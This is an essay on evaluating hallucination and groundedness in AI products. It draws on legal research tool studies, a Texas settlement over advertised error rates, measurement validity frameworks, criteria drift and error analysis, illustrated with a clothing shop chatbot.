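An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. Only answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

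| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

A fourth person who knew only the written criteria relabelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). The definitions were therefore clear enough for someone else to apply.

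A buyer can't judge which tool is more reliable from hallucination rates alone. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar rates, but Ask Practical Law AI often avoided errors by not giving a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers were hallucinations, compared with 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers also had more opportunities to contain an error because they were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

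The first version of the study did not include the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that this made the comparison unfair, because Ask Practical Law AI was not the Thomson Reuters product comparable to Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters made the same complaint in a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), and asked researchers to set benchmarks and definitions together with the industry. However, it had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times. It granted access after they published, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

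LexisNexis advertised the first results, claiming in a headline that a Stanford study found Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its rival's product. The claim is correct by the study's definitions, but it uses the comparison that LawNext had called unfair. A buyer would also want to know that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on one question in six.

### Telling customers how reliable a product is

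Customers usually can't see how a company tested its product, so they will interpret a published rate using their own idea of an error. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues argue that this is true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also keep that promise. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

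Thomson Reuters responded to the updated study by saying that its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask.

Both 90% and 42% could be correct. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test whether companies had solved hallucination, as some companies claimed, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. Thomson Reuters may also have counted as accurate some answers that Magesh and colleagues would call misgrounded or incomplete. Lawyers who ask routine questions might find the company's figure more relevant, but they would need to see its questions and grading rules to be sure.

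The two sides also disagree about how much a bad citation matters. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), Westlaw's head of product management, counts wrong references in otherwise correct answers as low-risk errors, because lawyers will notice them when they read the cited cases. He uses the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. Magesh and colleagues think misleading citations may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They also found that the Westlaw tool repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, an error that a lawyer cannot catch by following the citation. Dahn concedes that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

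Texas treated a similar claim as a consumer protection matter. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patient records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000.

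WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that the state's attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024. His office alleged that the company's advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The disclosures must include how the metrics are calculated, according to State AG Report.

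Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its stated error rate was accurate, so the settlement did not establish the true rate. The company told HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can cancel it after one year on request. According to Healthcare Dive, it also stressed that the settlement was not financial.

The advertised rates show why a hospital would want the disclosures. The two limits are equal, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000, so the two claims differ only if "critical" and "severe" mean different things. The settlement describes a hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading", which could cover a summary that omits an allergy, but a hospital would still need to know whether that omission counts as severe and whether the rate is per summary, per sentence or per fact. If the rate is per summary, the calculation used for the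 shop's refund promises implies that reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucination before the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

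## Defining the concept before measuring it

Under the Texas settlement, Pieces had to explain or substantiate error rates that it was already advertising. A team can instead define groundedness in writing before anyone builds an instrument to measure it.

The main reason to define a concept before measuring it is that nobody can tell whether an instrument works without knowing what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a judge model marks the reply "You can return the jacket within 30 days" as grounded, although the clothing shop accepts only unworn items. An engineer thinks the judge made a mistake, and a manager thinks it was right. If the shop has a written definition that says whether a grounded reply can leave out conditions, they can look up the answer. Otherwise they may spend weeks adjusting the judge when their disagreement is about what "grounded" means.

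A more capable judge would not resolve the problem. In the trip-planning experiment, Rodrigues found that three capable judges reproduced the original judge's error when he scored their labels the same way.

Researchers often seem to choose a metric before defining what it should measure. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details from 14,171 conference papers and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common kinds of open-ended text generation. General-purpose metrics such as BLEU were used across many tasks without a clear link to any particular quality. Yang and colleagues inferred this from which metrics and criteria appeared in the same papers, so some papers may have explained the link in words. Of the papers from 2025, 46% used judge models, but only 16% checked a judge against human ratings.

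### Four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring democracy or ideology, which social scientists have done for more than fifty years. They adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

| Level | What it contains | At the clothing shop |
|---|---|---|
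| Background concept | everything people understand by a word | "grounded" as true, as cited, as not made up, or as supported by the policy |
| Systematized concept | one explicit definition | a page stating what counts as grounded |
| Measurement instruments | whatever produces the labels and scores | annotation guidelines, a judge model with its prompt, a rule for averaging |
| Measurements | the results | 91% of replies passed |

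Wallach and colleagues illustrate the steps with text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. A team might narrow this to three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and consult research in linguistics and psychology for typical patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs in an output is an *indicator*, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. The team then decides who will do the counting and writes guidelines for them.

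Many benchmarks skip the second level. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, start from broad definitions and leave crowdworkers to decide, perhaps inconsistently, whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

*LLJ Cards* explains that, in this framework, a judge's scores are valid if people can meaningfully interpret them in terms of the systematized concept. A manager who complains that the judge ignores politeness is therefore criticising the shop's definition, so replacing the judge would not help.

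Defining the concept does not fully specify a measurement. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) uses a template with four blanks: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. The shop might measure the share (amount) of grounded (concept) replies (instances) to customers' questions in May (population). If its engineers used only trick questions, they would probably overestimate how often the chatbot misleads ordinary customers. The dispute over the accuracy of Westlaw's tool was partly about which population of questions to use.

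Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help anyone decide what to measure or what to do with the results. It could have given P15's team a clearer definition of groundedness, but no reason to prefer groundedness to relevance and no threshold for withdrawing the product.

### Separating arguments about meaning from arguments about instruments

Wallach and colleagues' main claim is that the second level gives non-specialists a way into the discussion. They distinguish *conceptual debates*, about whether the definition is right, from *operational debates*, about whether the instruments measure what the definition describes. A shop assistant who deals with returns may know that customers get angry when nobody warns them about the condition on wear. The assistant could easily raise this when reading a written definition, but might not notice that a judge's prompt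 leaves the condition out.

In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational". A software audit would be unlikely to reveal that omission, but it could find a bug that left one indicator out of the total, which those people would have no way of seeing.

The two debates overlap somewhat. Wallach and colleagues expect teams to revise a definition when it proves too expensive or impractical to apply, and some researchers doubt that anyone can settle criteria before reading outputs. Suppose the shop's judge keeps missing dropped conditions, as the judges of clinical notes often missed omissions. The engineers might want to remove them from the definition. If they do so without asking the shop assistants again, the people who know most about the harm will have no say in the change.

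### A written definition of groundedness

P15's question to her colleagues named the sources but left the rest of the definition open. The shop's definition could be a page that begins like this:

| Part | The shop's ruling |
|---|---|
| Purpose | to find out, before a new version goes live, whether the chatbot invents or misstates the shop's terms |
| Sources | the returns policy and delivery page in force when the chatbot replied |
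| Unit | one statement about the shop's terms, together with its conditions |
| Permitted inferences | paraphrase, calculations with dates, and the use of facts the customer gave about the order |
| Exclusions | greetings, opinions, offers to fetch a colleague, and statements about anything other than the shop's terms |

The page also needs a rule for combining the labels. Here, a reply passes if the sources support every statement that counts. The score is the share of replies that pass, excluding replies with no such statements.

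Suppose a customer writes that an unworn jacket arrived on 3 May, and the chatbot answers, "You can return it until 2 June." The reply passes because the customer has said the jacket is unworn and the deadline can be calculated from the arrival date. The same reply fails when another customer gives the date but doesn't say whether the jacket has been worn. "The Leeds branch accepts returns" also fails if neither page mentions Leeds, even if it is true. A fourth reply, "That jacket is very popular," does not count towards the score. One of the three replies that count has passed, so the score is 33%.

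The purpose of the measurement affects the other rulings. This shop wants to catch misstatements of its terms, so it fails replies that drop a condition. A developer who only wanted to know how often the model makes things up might give dropped conditions a separate label.

A table like this can look more precise than it is. "Paraphrase" is still vague. An annotator might accept "a month" as a paraphrase of "30 days", but a customer who is told "a month" and receives a jacket on 3 May could try to return it on 3 June, a day late. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a full definition of a complex concept might take several pages and still not cover every case. The shop can add rulings as new cases appear. If it can't agree on a ruling, it can show the disagreement by reporting both results, for example a pass rate of 91% if "a month" is acceptable and 85% if it isn't.

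Writing definitions also takes time. Wallach and colleagues reply that people who already think about their assumptions should find it fairly easy to write them down, but they concede that changing a whole field's habits would be a lot of work. Practitioners' accounts partly support both sides. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners for *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*. Two said they lacked time even to look for publicly available instruments. But 11 had concerns about the instruments' validity, including conflicting definitions of the same harm, and 11 found them not specific enough, for example because the data was too general for customer service chats. A team that saves time by adopting an instrument without a definition may lose that time later working out what the scores mean.

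A small shop could probably write its page in an afternoon and correct it after labelling some replies. A hospital would have good reason to spend much longer, because Wallach and colleagues recommend stronger evidence of validity when the stakes are high.

### Seven questions about validity

Once a team has a definition, it can look for evidence that the definition and the instruments are any good. Wallach and colleagues list seven *lenses of validity*, each a different source of such evidence. For groundedness at the shop, they lead to questions like these:

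| Lens | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable to staff who answer customers' questions? |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the important aspects of support, such as conditions, and leave out other things, such as tone? |
| Convergent validity | Do the judge's labels match those of trained people who use the same definition? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from relevance scores when a supported reply is off topic? |
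| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fall, as they should, when the chatbot can no longer read the returns policy? |
| Predictive validity | Do conversations with low-scoring replies lead to more disputes about refunds? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when the team relies on the scores? Does the chatbot start pasting in the whole policy? |

The shop can ask about face and content validity before it has any scores. It can also try to foresee the consequences of its definition. The other four questions require measurements.

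To check content validity, the shop should ask whether people dispute the meaning of groundedness, whether its definition picks out the right features of a reply, and whether it combines those features properly. A rule that fails a whole reply for one unsupported statement might combine those features badly if most such statements are harmless.

If the shop's judge often disagrees with Microsoft's groundedness evaluator, the judge may be making mistakes, or the two may be using different definitions, since Microsoft's evaluator is instructed to deduct a point for missing details. If the shop instead compares two instruments built from the same written definition, a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is making mistakes.

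Many teams check a judge only against a set of human labels, which Wallach and colleagues regard as a very narrow test of validity. The labels reflect whatever the annotators understood by groundedness, so a judge can match them closely and still miss whatever the annotators missed. Passing more of the seven checks should increase a team's confidence, but no particular number of passes makes an instrument valid, and Wallach and colleagues say there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough.

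### What correlations cannot decide

Four of the lenses involve comparing scores with other data, and a team could make all four comparisons without discussing what its scores should mean. The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron describe this problem in research on happiness and life satisfaction.

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, accept the theory behind validation. A questionnaire on well-being should start from a plausible account of well-being, people's answers should track it, and the results should fit what researchers already know. But they argue that validation in practice is "theory avoidant", because researchers concentrate on statistical tests and neglect the account of well-being.

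One of their examples is PANAS, a popular 20-item mood questionnaire. It asks people whether they feel alert, attentive, strong or inspired, but not about joy, sadness, anxiety or tranquillity. Its developers started with a long list of English words for moods and shortened it with factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of answers that vary together. The final list gave much the same results as a longer one would. A word like "attentive" could therefore stay on the list because its correlations were distinctive, even though feeling attentive probably matters less to a good life than feeling joyful.

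Correlations may also fail to show which of two measures is better. In one global survey, people's evaluations of their lives correlated more closely with material prosperity, while their feelings correlated with other things, such as being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Both patterns are plausible, so researchers could accept either measure as valid. To choose between them, they would need a view about what makes a life go well.

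The shop could face a similar choice between two judges, one that fails replies for dropping conditions and one that doesn't. The strict judge's scores might predict complaints from customers who brought back worn jackets, while the lenient judge's scores might predict complaints about invented discounts. Both judges would have some predictive validity, but the shop would still have to decide which failures it meant by "ungrounded".

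Alexandrova and Haybron propose an additional test, *normative validity*, which a measure passes if it reflects what is important about the construct. They would accept a brief discussion of this in each validation paper. For groundedness, the discussion would explain why support from these particular documents matters, which is why the shop's definition includes a purpose.

They use well-known questionnaires to illustrate a risk and do not try to measure how common it is. Their criticism applies less to Wallach and colleagues' full method, which begins with a definition and examines its content. It applies fully to a team that uses only the method's statistical checks.

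### Trying out a definition with 23 people

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) put the idea of conceptual debates into practice in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the paper by Wallach and colleagues, so this was not an independent test.

The researchers used an existing definition of *erasure*, a kind of speech that disempowers social groups by treating people as more alike than they are. The definition came with a list of 12 patterns, including denying that a group exists, denying its suffering and conflating it with another group. Twenty-three people in New York each attended one of six two-hour workshops. Participants gave examples from their own lives before hearing the term, then proposed definitions and wrote further examples. Next they sorted sentences into erasure,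 harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They saw the researchers' definition only after this sorting, and finished by discussing longer scenarios.

Participants largely confirmed the core of the definition. They also said erasure disempowers groups and reinforces social hierarchies, and many of their examples matched the list. One recalled being told "you're a Chinese guy" after saying he was Taiwanese. Six of the 12 patterns did not appear in anyone's examples, though participants accepted those patterns when they saw them. Acceptance is weaker evidence than an unprompted example because, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, people shown a definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

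They disagreed with it, or found it unclear, on several points:

- Many labelled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not erasure, because straight people are not a marginalised group. The definition did not specify which groups and hierarchies qualify.
- They accepted "This event is limited to women only" as merely exclusionary. A version telling trans women to make their own spaces was erasure, because it implied that they are not women.
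- Some wanted to know who was speaking, and were unsure how to apply that question to an AI system.
- They saw erasure in patterns across many outputs, while the definition concerned individual utterances. One participant said that a system which assumed a heterosexual couple in a love story even after 100 requests would be erasing people, though a single story would not.

The last point is a dispute about the unit of measurement, and it could easily arise with groundedness. A chatbot that always quotes the 30-day limit and never mentions store credit may give a misleading picture of the shop's terms, even if each reply counts as grounded when judged on its own.

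Nguyen and colleagues invited people to object, but they decided which objections counted. They proposed adding the failure to credit a group's cultural contributions, such as selling mahjong as a new invention. Some participants also thought labels like "anti-vaxxer" erased people by dismissing their views, but the researchers were more hesitant about these because they refer to political or ideological positions. Other researchers or participants might have drawn the line elsewhere. The participants leaned liberal, and 17 of the 23 were aged 25 to 34.

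A company has similar discretion over its own definitions. The shop can ask customers whether leaving out a condition misleads them, but its managers may overrule the customers if a stricter definition would delay a launch. Recording who objected, and why the managers disagreed, would at least let others challenge the decision.

Participants received $75 each, or $1,725 in total, which many companies could afford. But designing and running the workshops and analysing the transcripts must have taken a lot of staff time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that others could manage with three of the six activities: collecting experiences, sorting examples and reviewing the definition.

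The study stopped before anyone built an instrument, so it provides no evidence that the discussions led to better measurements. Researchers could test this by building one judge from the original definition and another from the revised one, then comparing both judges' scores with labels from new participants. That would show whether the revision brought the scores closer to what such people mean by erasure, but not whether their meaning is the right one.

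### A standard list of names and definitions

A team does not have to write every definition from scratch. QCET, a list of 114 quality criteria by Belz and colleagues, gives each criterion a single definition so that evaluations using the same criterion name would be comparable.

Belz and colleagues compiled the list of criteria from three surveys covering 933 evaluations. One was the earlier review by Howcroft and colleagues. Belz and colleagues conducted the other two themselves, examining 120 papers from 2022 to 2024 that contained 455 evaluations. These evaluations added only 19 new criteria, which suggests that the list already covered most of what researchers were measuring.

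To identify a criterion, they asked what made a system better in each evaluation. One study timed eight people using a dialogue system to book flights, and another timed 200 people searching the web. In both studies, a better system lets people finish sooner, so both belong under "Task Completion Speed". The list groups criteria partly by what an evaluator compares the output with: nothing else, the input, a set of target outputs, or something outside the system.

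Several entries cover parts of what people call groundedness. Suppose the shop's chatbot receives documents that give a 30-day limit and do not mention branches. In fact, the limit is now 60 days, and the Leeds branch accepts returns.

| Criterion | What counts as an error | "You have 30 days" | "Leeds accepts returns" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual Truth | a real-world untruth | error | no error |
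| Consistency with Input | an inconsistency with the input | no error | no error |
| Absence of Additions | content missing from the input | no error | error |
| Relative Factual Accuracy | an untruth according to a given source | no error | unclear |

Readers would learn much more from a report that used these names than from one that said only "groundedness". But a standard definition can still leave a gap, as the unclear case shows. Belz and colleagues describe the source in Relative Factual Accuracy as a "closed world", which in logic usually means that anything it does not state is false, but they do not say whether they mean that here. They also assume that the source does not contradict itself, so this entry would not help a company with two conflicting staff handbooks. A team would still have to make its own decisions about sources, units and permitted inferences.

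The list has authority because Belz and colleagues included only criteria that researchers had already used. This makes it easier to connect with published work, but it leaves out any quality that customers care about and researchers have never measured. Belz and colleagues suggest that regulators could build the names of the criteria into standards for complying with the EU AI Act. If that happened, people affected by an AI system would have more reason to want a say in the definitions.

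Yang and colleagues had to add six entries to an earlier version of the list, which had 111, when they used a language model to match criteria from their papers to it. Two annotators checked 155 of the matches and gave them average marks of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. The list therefore seems to work for sorting evaluations after the fact. Yang and colleagues did not test whether researchers would consult it before choosing what to measure, which is harder to predict.

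## Finding out what matters by reading outputs

The clothing shop's written definition covers invented and misstated terms because the team expected those failures. When the team reads real replies, it might find the chatbot telling customers who are two days late that they can't return a jacket, without mentioning store credit. The definition doesn't cover this omission because nobody anticipated it.

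*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise argument that nobody can fully specify criteria in advance. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet and leave the other sheets alone. Three criteria seem to cover this: the column exists, the totals are right, and the other sheets are unchanged. If one agent writes formulas and another pastes in the same numbers, both pass, although only the formulas will update when the user edits the data. This gap in the criteria is easy to miss until two attempts differ, and nobody can list all the ways outputs will differ before seeing any.

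Definitions written before reading outputs can still be useful, since an experienced spreadsheet user might have asked for formulas at the start. But a team should test its definition against outputs and expect to revise it.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) uses the term *criteria drift* for changes in people's criteria as they grade outputs. In its study, nine practitioners spent up to 40 minutes using a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks for a program. The program used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and wrote several versions of a check for each criterion, as code or as instructions for a judge model. It then kept the version that agreed best with the person's grades.

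Participants had to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later required only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another was unsure whether the program could list "Nike" when the tweet contained the hashtag "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

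Drift also makes the grades less reliable. One participant twice gave an output a failing grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A check fitted to such grades would follow a standard that the participant had partly abandoned. Participants' answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to how courts refine legal standards as new cases arrive. The sessions were too short to test whether the criteria would eventually settle. Most participants were also working on a task the researchers had chosen, whereas a shop assistant who has handled returns for ten years would probably start with firmer criteria.

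### Learning from outputs or lowering the standard

The change from "all" to "most" could have been a sensible correction, or it could have lowered the standard because the model could not meet it. An engineer at the shop who has read fifty replies that leave out the condition about wear may decide the omission is harmless. That may be because customers already know the rule, or because the engineer has got used to not seeing it.

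Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found signs of both. Five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services wrote criteria after reading only a prompt, and again after reading three answers from language models. The experts did learn something from the answers. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so she added the paleo diet and carb cycling to her list of things to exclude. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before they saw the answers, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

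However, all the groups also started asking for features that the answers already had. After seeing an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, one dietitian wanted answers to say right away whether a product was an ideal choice. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of criteria drift is *overfitting*, where a standard suits the examples someone has seen but works poorly on others. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and review outputs later for errors and omissions. This records what the experts originally wanted, but the researchers have not tested whether it leads to better scores.

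In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 IBM employees refine criteria with the help of a judge model. The employees evaluated article summaries, an office party invitation for inclusiveness, and a chatbot's answers for faithfulness to a personnel document. They did each task twice, once judging outputs individually and once comparing them in pairs. They could revise their criteria and rerun the judge until satisfied, and they ran 131 evaluations in total.

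When participants judged outputs individually, they most often revised a definition by making it more specific (37% of changes). Some definitions became so specific that they worked for only one article. For example, one required a good summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date. Participants also interpreted faithfulness differently. One asked whether the answer contained hallucinations, another whether it answered the question correctly based on the document, and a third whether the employee had claimed only the fare that company policy allowed.

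Some participants changed their own expected answers to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanations. This was not always a mistake. One participant said the judge had applied their faithfulness criterion more accurately than they had. But when people change their labels to match the judge, their agreement with it is no longer good evidence that the judge is right. A team can avoid this problem by having someone label a separate set of outputs before seeing the judge's verdicts, and not changing those labels afterward.

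Hasanbeig and colleagues tried to measure whether revising criteria against outputs improves grading. On spreadsheet tasks, their finished criteria passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for criteria that a model wrote from only the task and the original spreadsheet. This difference is weak evidence for the value of reading outputs, because their system was also given the changes a correct solution would make, and revising the criteria against a single output did not change the grading.

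Revising the criteria against attempts by three different models was more promising. AI reviewers examined 19 sets of criteria that changed only under this method, and judged 11 better, four worse and four neither. The harmful changes included accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Comparing outputs shows where they differ, so it is least useful for finding faults they share. If the shop's chatbot never mentions store credit, someone has to read its replies alongside the policy to notice the omission.

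### Error analysis step by step

Shreya Shankar, who led the study of criteria drift, teaches a course on evaluating AI products with the consultant Hamel Husain. Their online guide, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, describes a procedure called *error analysis*, which works roughly like this:

1. Collect about 100 varied conversations, including the documents the software retrieved.
2. Read at least 30 without AI help, and write a note about anything that makes the product less useful. If one fault causes others, note the earliest.
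3. Read more, perhaps with an AI agent suggesting similar cases, until new conversations stop revealing new kinds of failure.
4. Group similar notes, and count the conversations in each group.
5. Fix whatever is easy to fix, and write a pass-or-fail check for each important failure that remains.
6. Repeat the process after any significant change to the product.

If the shop did this with 100 conversations, and no conversation had more than one failure, it might get these results:

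| Failure | Conversations | Would a groundedness check catch it? | Narrower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out that the item must be unworn | 14 | depends on the ruling | a judge model looks for the condition in every offer of a return |
| Does not mention store credit after the deadline | 9 | no | a judge model looks for store credit in replies to late customers |
| Counts the 30 days from the order date | 6 | yes | code calculates the deadline from the delivery date |
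| Answers a different question | 3 | no | a judge model compares the reply with the question |
| Promises free return shipping | 2 | yes | a judge model looks for promises about shipping costs |

A general groundedness check would pass 92% of these conversations if dropped conditions are acceptable and 78% if they aren't. An engineer couldn't tell from either figure what to fix, but with the table could start by adding an instruction to mention the condition about wear. A narrower check can also measure failures as a share of the replies that offered a return, which is more informative than a share of all replies. If only 40 of the 100 replies offered a return, the 14 that left out the condition make up 35% of the offers.

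The narrower check still needs a definition, but that is a much smaller question than what "grounded" means. For instance, the team has to decide whether a reply can leave out the condition when the customer has already said the jacket is unworn.

Testing a judge model takes more reading. The guide recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure, ideally with at least 30 failures in the set used to adjust the judge and another 30 in the set used to test it. With 14 failures per 100 conversations, the shop would need to read about 430 conversations to find 60 failures, unless it searched for likely cases. The guide therefore reserves judge models for problems that persist after simple repairs, and recommends code for anything code can check, such as a deadline.

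A judge may not follow a narrow criterion even when it is clearly written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for each of 1,000 conversations about health, so the judge's verdict should have reversed too. It did for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so errors in them may explain some of the failures. The shop could run a similar test by telling its judge to fail replies that *do* mention the condition about wear.

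Error analysis can also miss rare failures. If 1% of conversations contain an invented promise of a refund, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a failure this serious, the shop should write a check for it before finding an example. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing checks before building a feature, but they accept that it may work for specific rules, such as never mentioning competitors.

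### Ready-made metrics and one person's judgement

Husain and Shankar criticize ready-made metrics. *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (hamel.dev, 2025) quotes a course instructor who says these metrics waste time at best and create unjustified confidence at worst. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) lists a hallucination score among the generic metrics that teams adopt when they should be asking what is breaking. Husain and Shankar do allow ready-made metrics for exploration. For example, the shop could sort its conversations by groundedness score and read the lowest-scoring ones.

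The Microsoft assistant for software engineers illustrates Husain and Shankar's concern about general scores. Missing documents caused far more of its recorded failures than grounding issues did, so a team that measured only groundedness would have missed most of the failures. Yet a company that summarises patient records does not have to read 100 summaries to know that it should look for invented diagnoses. The objection is strongest against teams that adopt a general score and never read the outputs behind it. Husain and Shankar call their advice "sharp opinions about what works in most cases", and their guide does not compare teams that followed it with teams that did not.

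Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Building eval systems that improve your AI product*, recommend that most small and medium-size companies give one expert the final say, a role they call the "benevolent dictator". For a product that analyses legal documents, this could be a lawyer. One person's labels are likely to be more consistent than a committee's, and nobody has to resolve conflicts between annotators. On Lenny's Podcast (2025), Husain said that many teams get bogged down by having a committee read outputs, and that the right person is often the product manager.

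This might have saved P15's colleagues a long discussion. A product manager deciding alone could easily have chosen groundedness too, but could then have explained the choice and ruled on borderline answers.

The disadvantage is that one person's labels cannot reveal a disagreement. If the shop's expert thinks everyone knows that worn clothes can't be returned, every reply that omits this condition will pass, and a judge that copies those labels will look accurate. Experts can also overlook what users notice. One of van der Maden's participants had tested a training chatbot with a younger Black woman, who found it patronising, although it hadn't seemed so to the developers. An expert's criteria can drift too, so the expert may judge the fifth reply and the ninety-fifth by different standards.

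A group can also agree on a bad choice, as the team did when everyone avoided ranking groundedness last. The shop could combine the two approaches by having several people read replies separately and one named person rule on the disputed cases. That person should write down each ruling and regrade any earlier replies it affects. A public service should consult more widely, because people who dislike one manager's ruling may have no other service to use.

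### The case for informal checks

Many teams start with a much less organised method than error analysis. Twelve of the participants interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues described "vibe checks", in which they tried out a system and judged it by feel. One called these checks irreplaceable. A designer of a creative writing assistant used a spreadsheet to compare prompts for different characters and marked whether each result sounded like a real person speaking.

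Van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks may be necessary adaptations to language models and not a sign of poor method. They give four reasons:

- General-purpose models may behave differently in a particular product than they do on benchmarks.
- Outputs vary from run to run, and users can legitimately disagree about which are correct.
- Familiar metrics often fail to indicate what to repair.
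- New evaluation frameworks can take more time to learn than they seem to be worth.

The first and third are good reasons to read outputs, but a team can do that systematically. Variation between runs is a reason to test more runs, which a quick informal check is unlikely to do. The effort needed to learn frameworks depends on today's tools and could fall.

The evidence for "necessary" is also thin. It consists of what 19 people said about their own work, and the study did not compare the products of teams that relied on vibe checks with those of other teams. The participants kept using the checks, which shows that they found them useful or easy, but a more formal method might have served them better. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on self-reports, and that recruiting through professional networks may have missed teams that had given up formal evaluation.

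Informal checks are easier to defend as a way of discovering what to measure. One participant used them to work out what to look for, then generated more outputs with different prompts and settings for users to rate. Another analyzed his own reactions to find out what he disliked, and turned what he found into evaluation criteria. Both produced something colleagues could examine, unlike a feeling that the chatbot is ready to launch.

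### How thermometers improved without a definition of temperature

Scientists have improved measures before they could define what they were measuring. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how this happened with thermometers. Early investigators could not check whether mercury expands evenly as temperature rises, because the check itself required a reliable thermometer.

Early investigators of temperature started with the sensation of hot and cold. They trusted instruments in which a fluid rose and fell because the readings agreed well enough with sensation, and then they used the instruments to correct it. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels different to each hand, but the instrument gives one reading. Investigators next looked for fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. When they found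 that water boiled at slightly different temperatures in different vessels, they used the steam above it, whose temperature was steadier.

Thermometers with different fluids still disagreed between the fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air of different densities. He could therefore prefer air without knowing the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. Each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which can then correct the first.

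A team could begin with a provisional measure of groundedness and check it against rough reference points, since almost everyone would pass a sentence copied from the policy and fail one that describes an invented refund. The team can also repeat measurements to see whether they agree, and remove the policy from the chatbot's documents to see whether the score falls.

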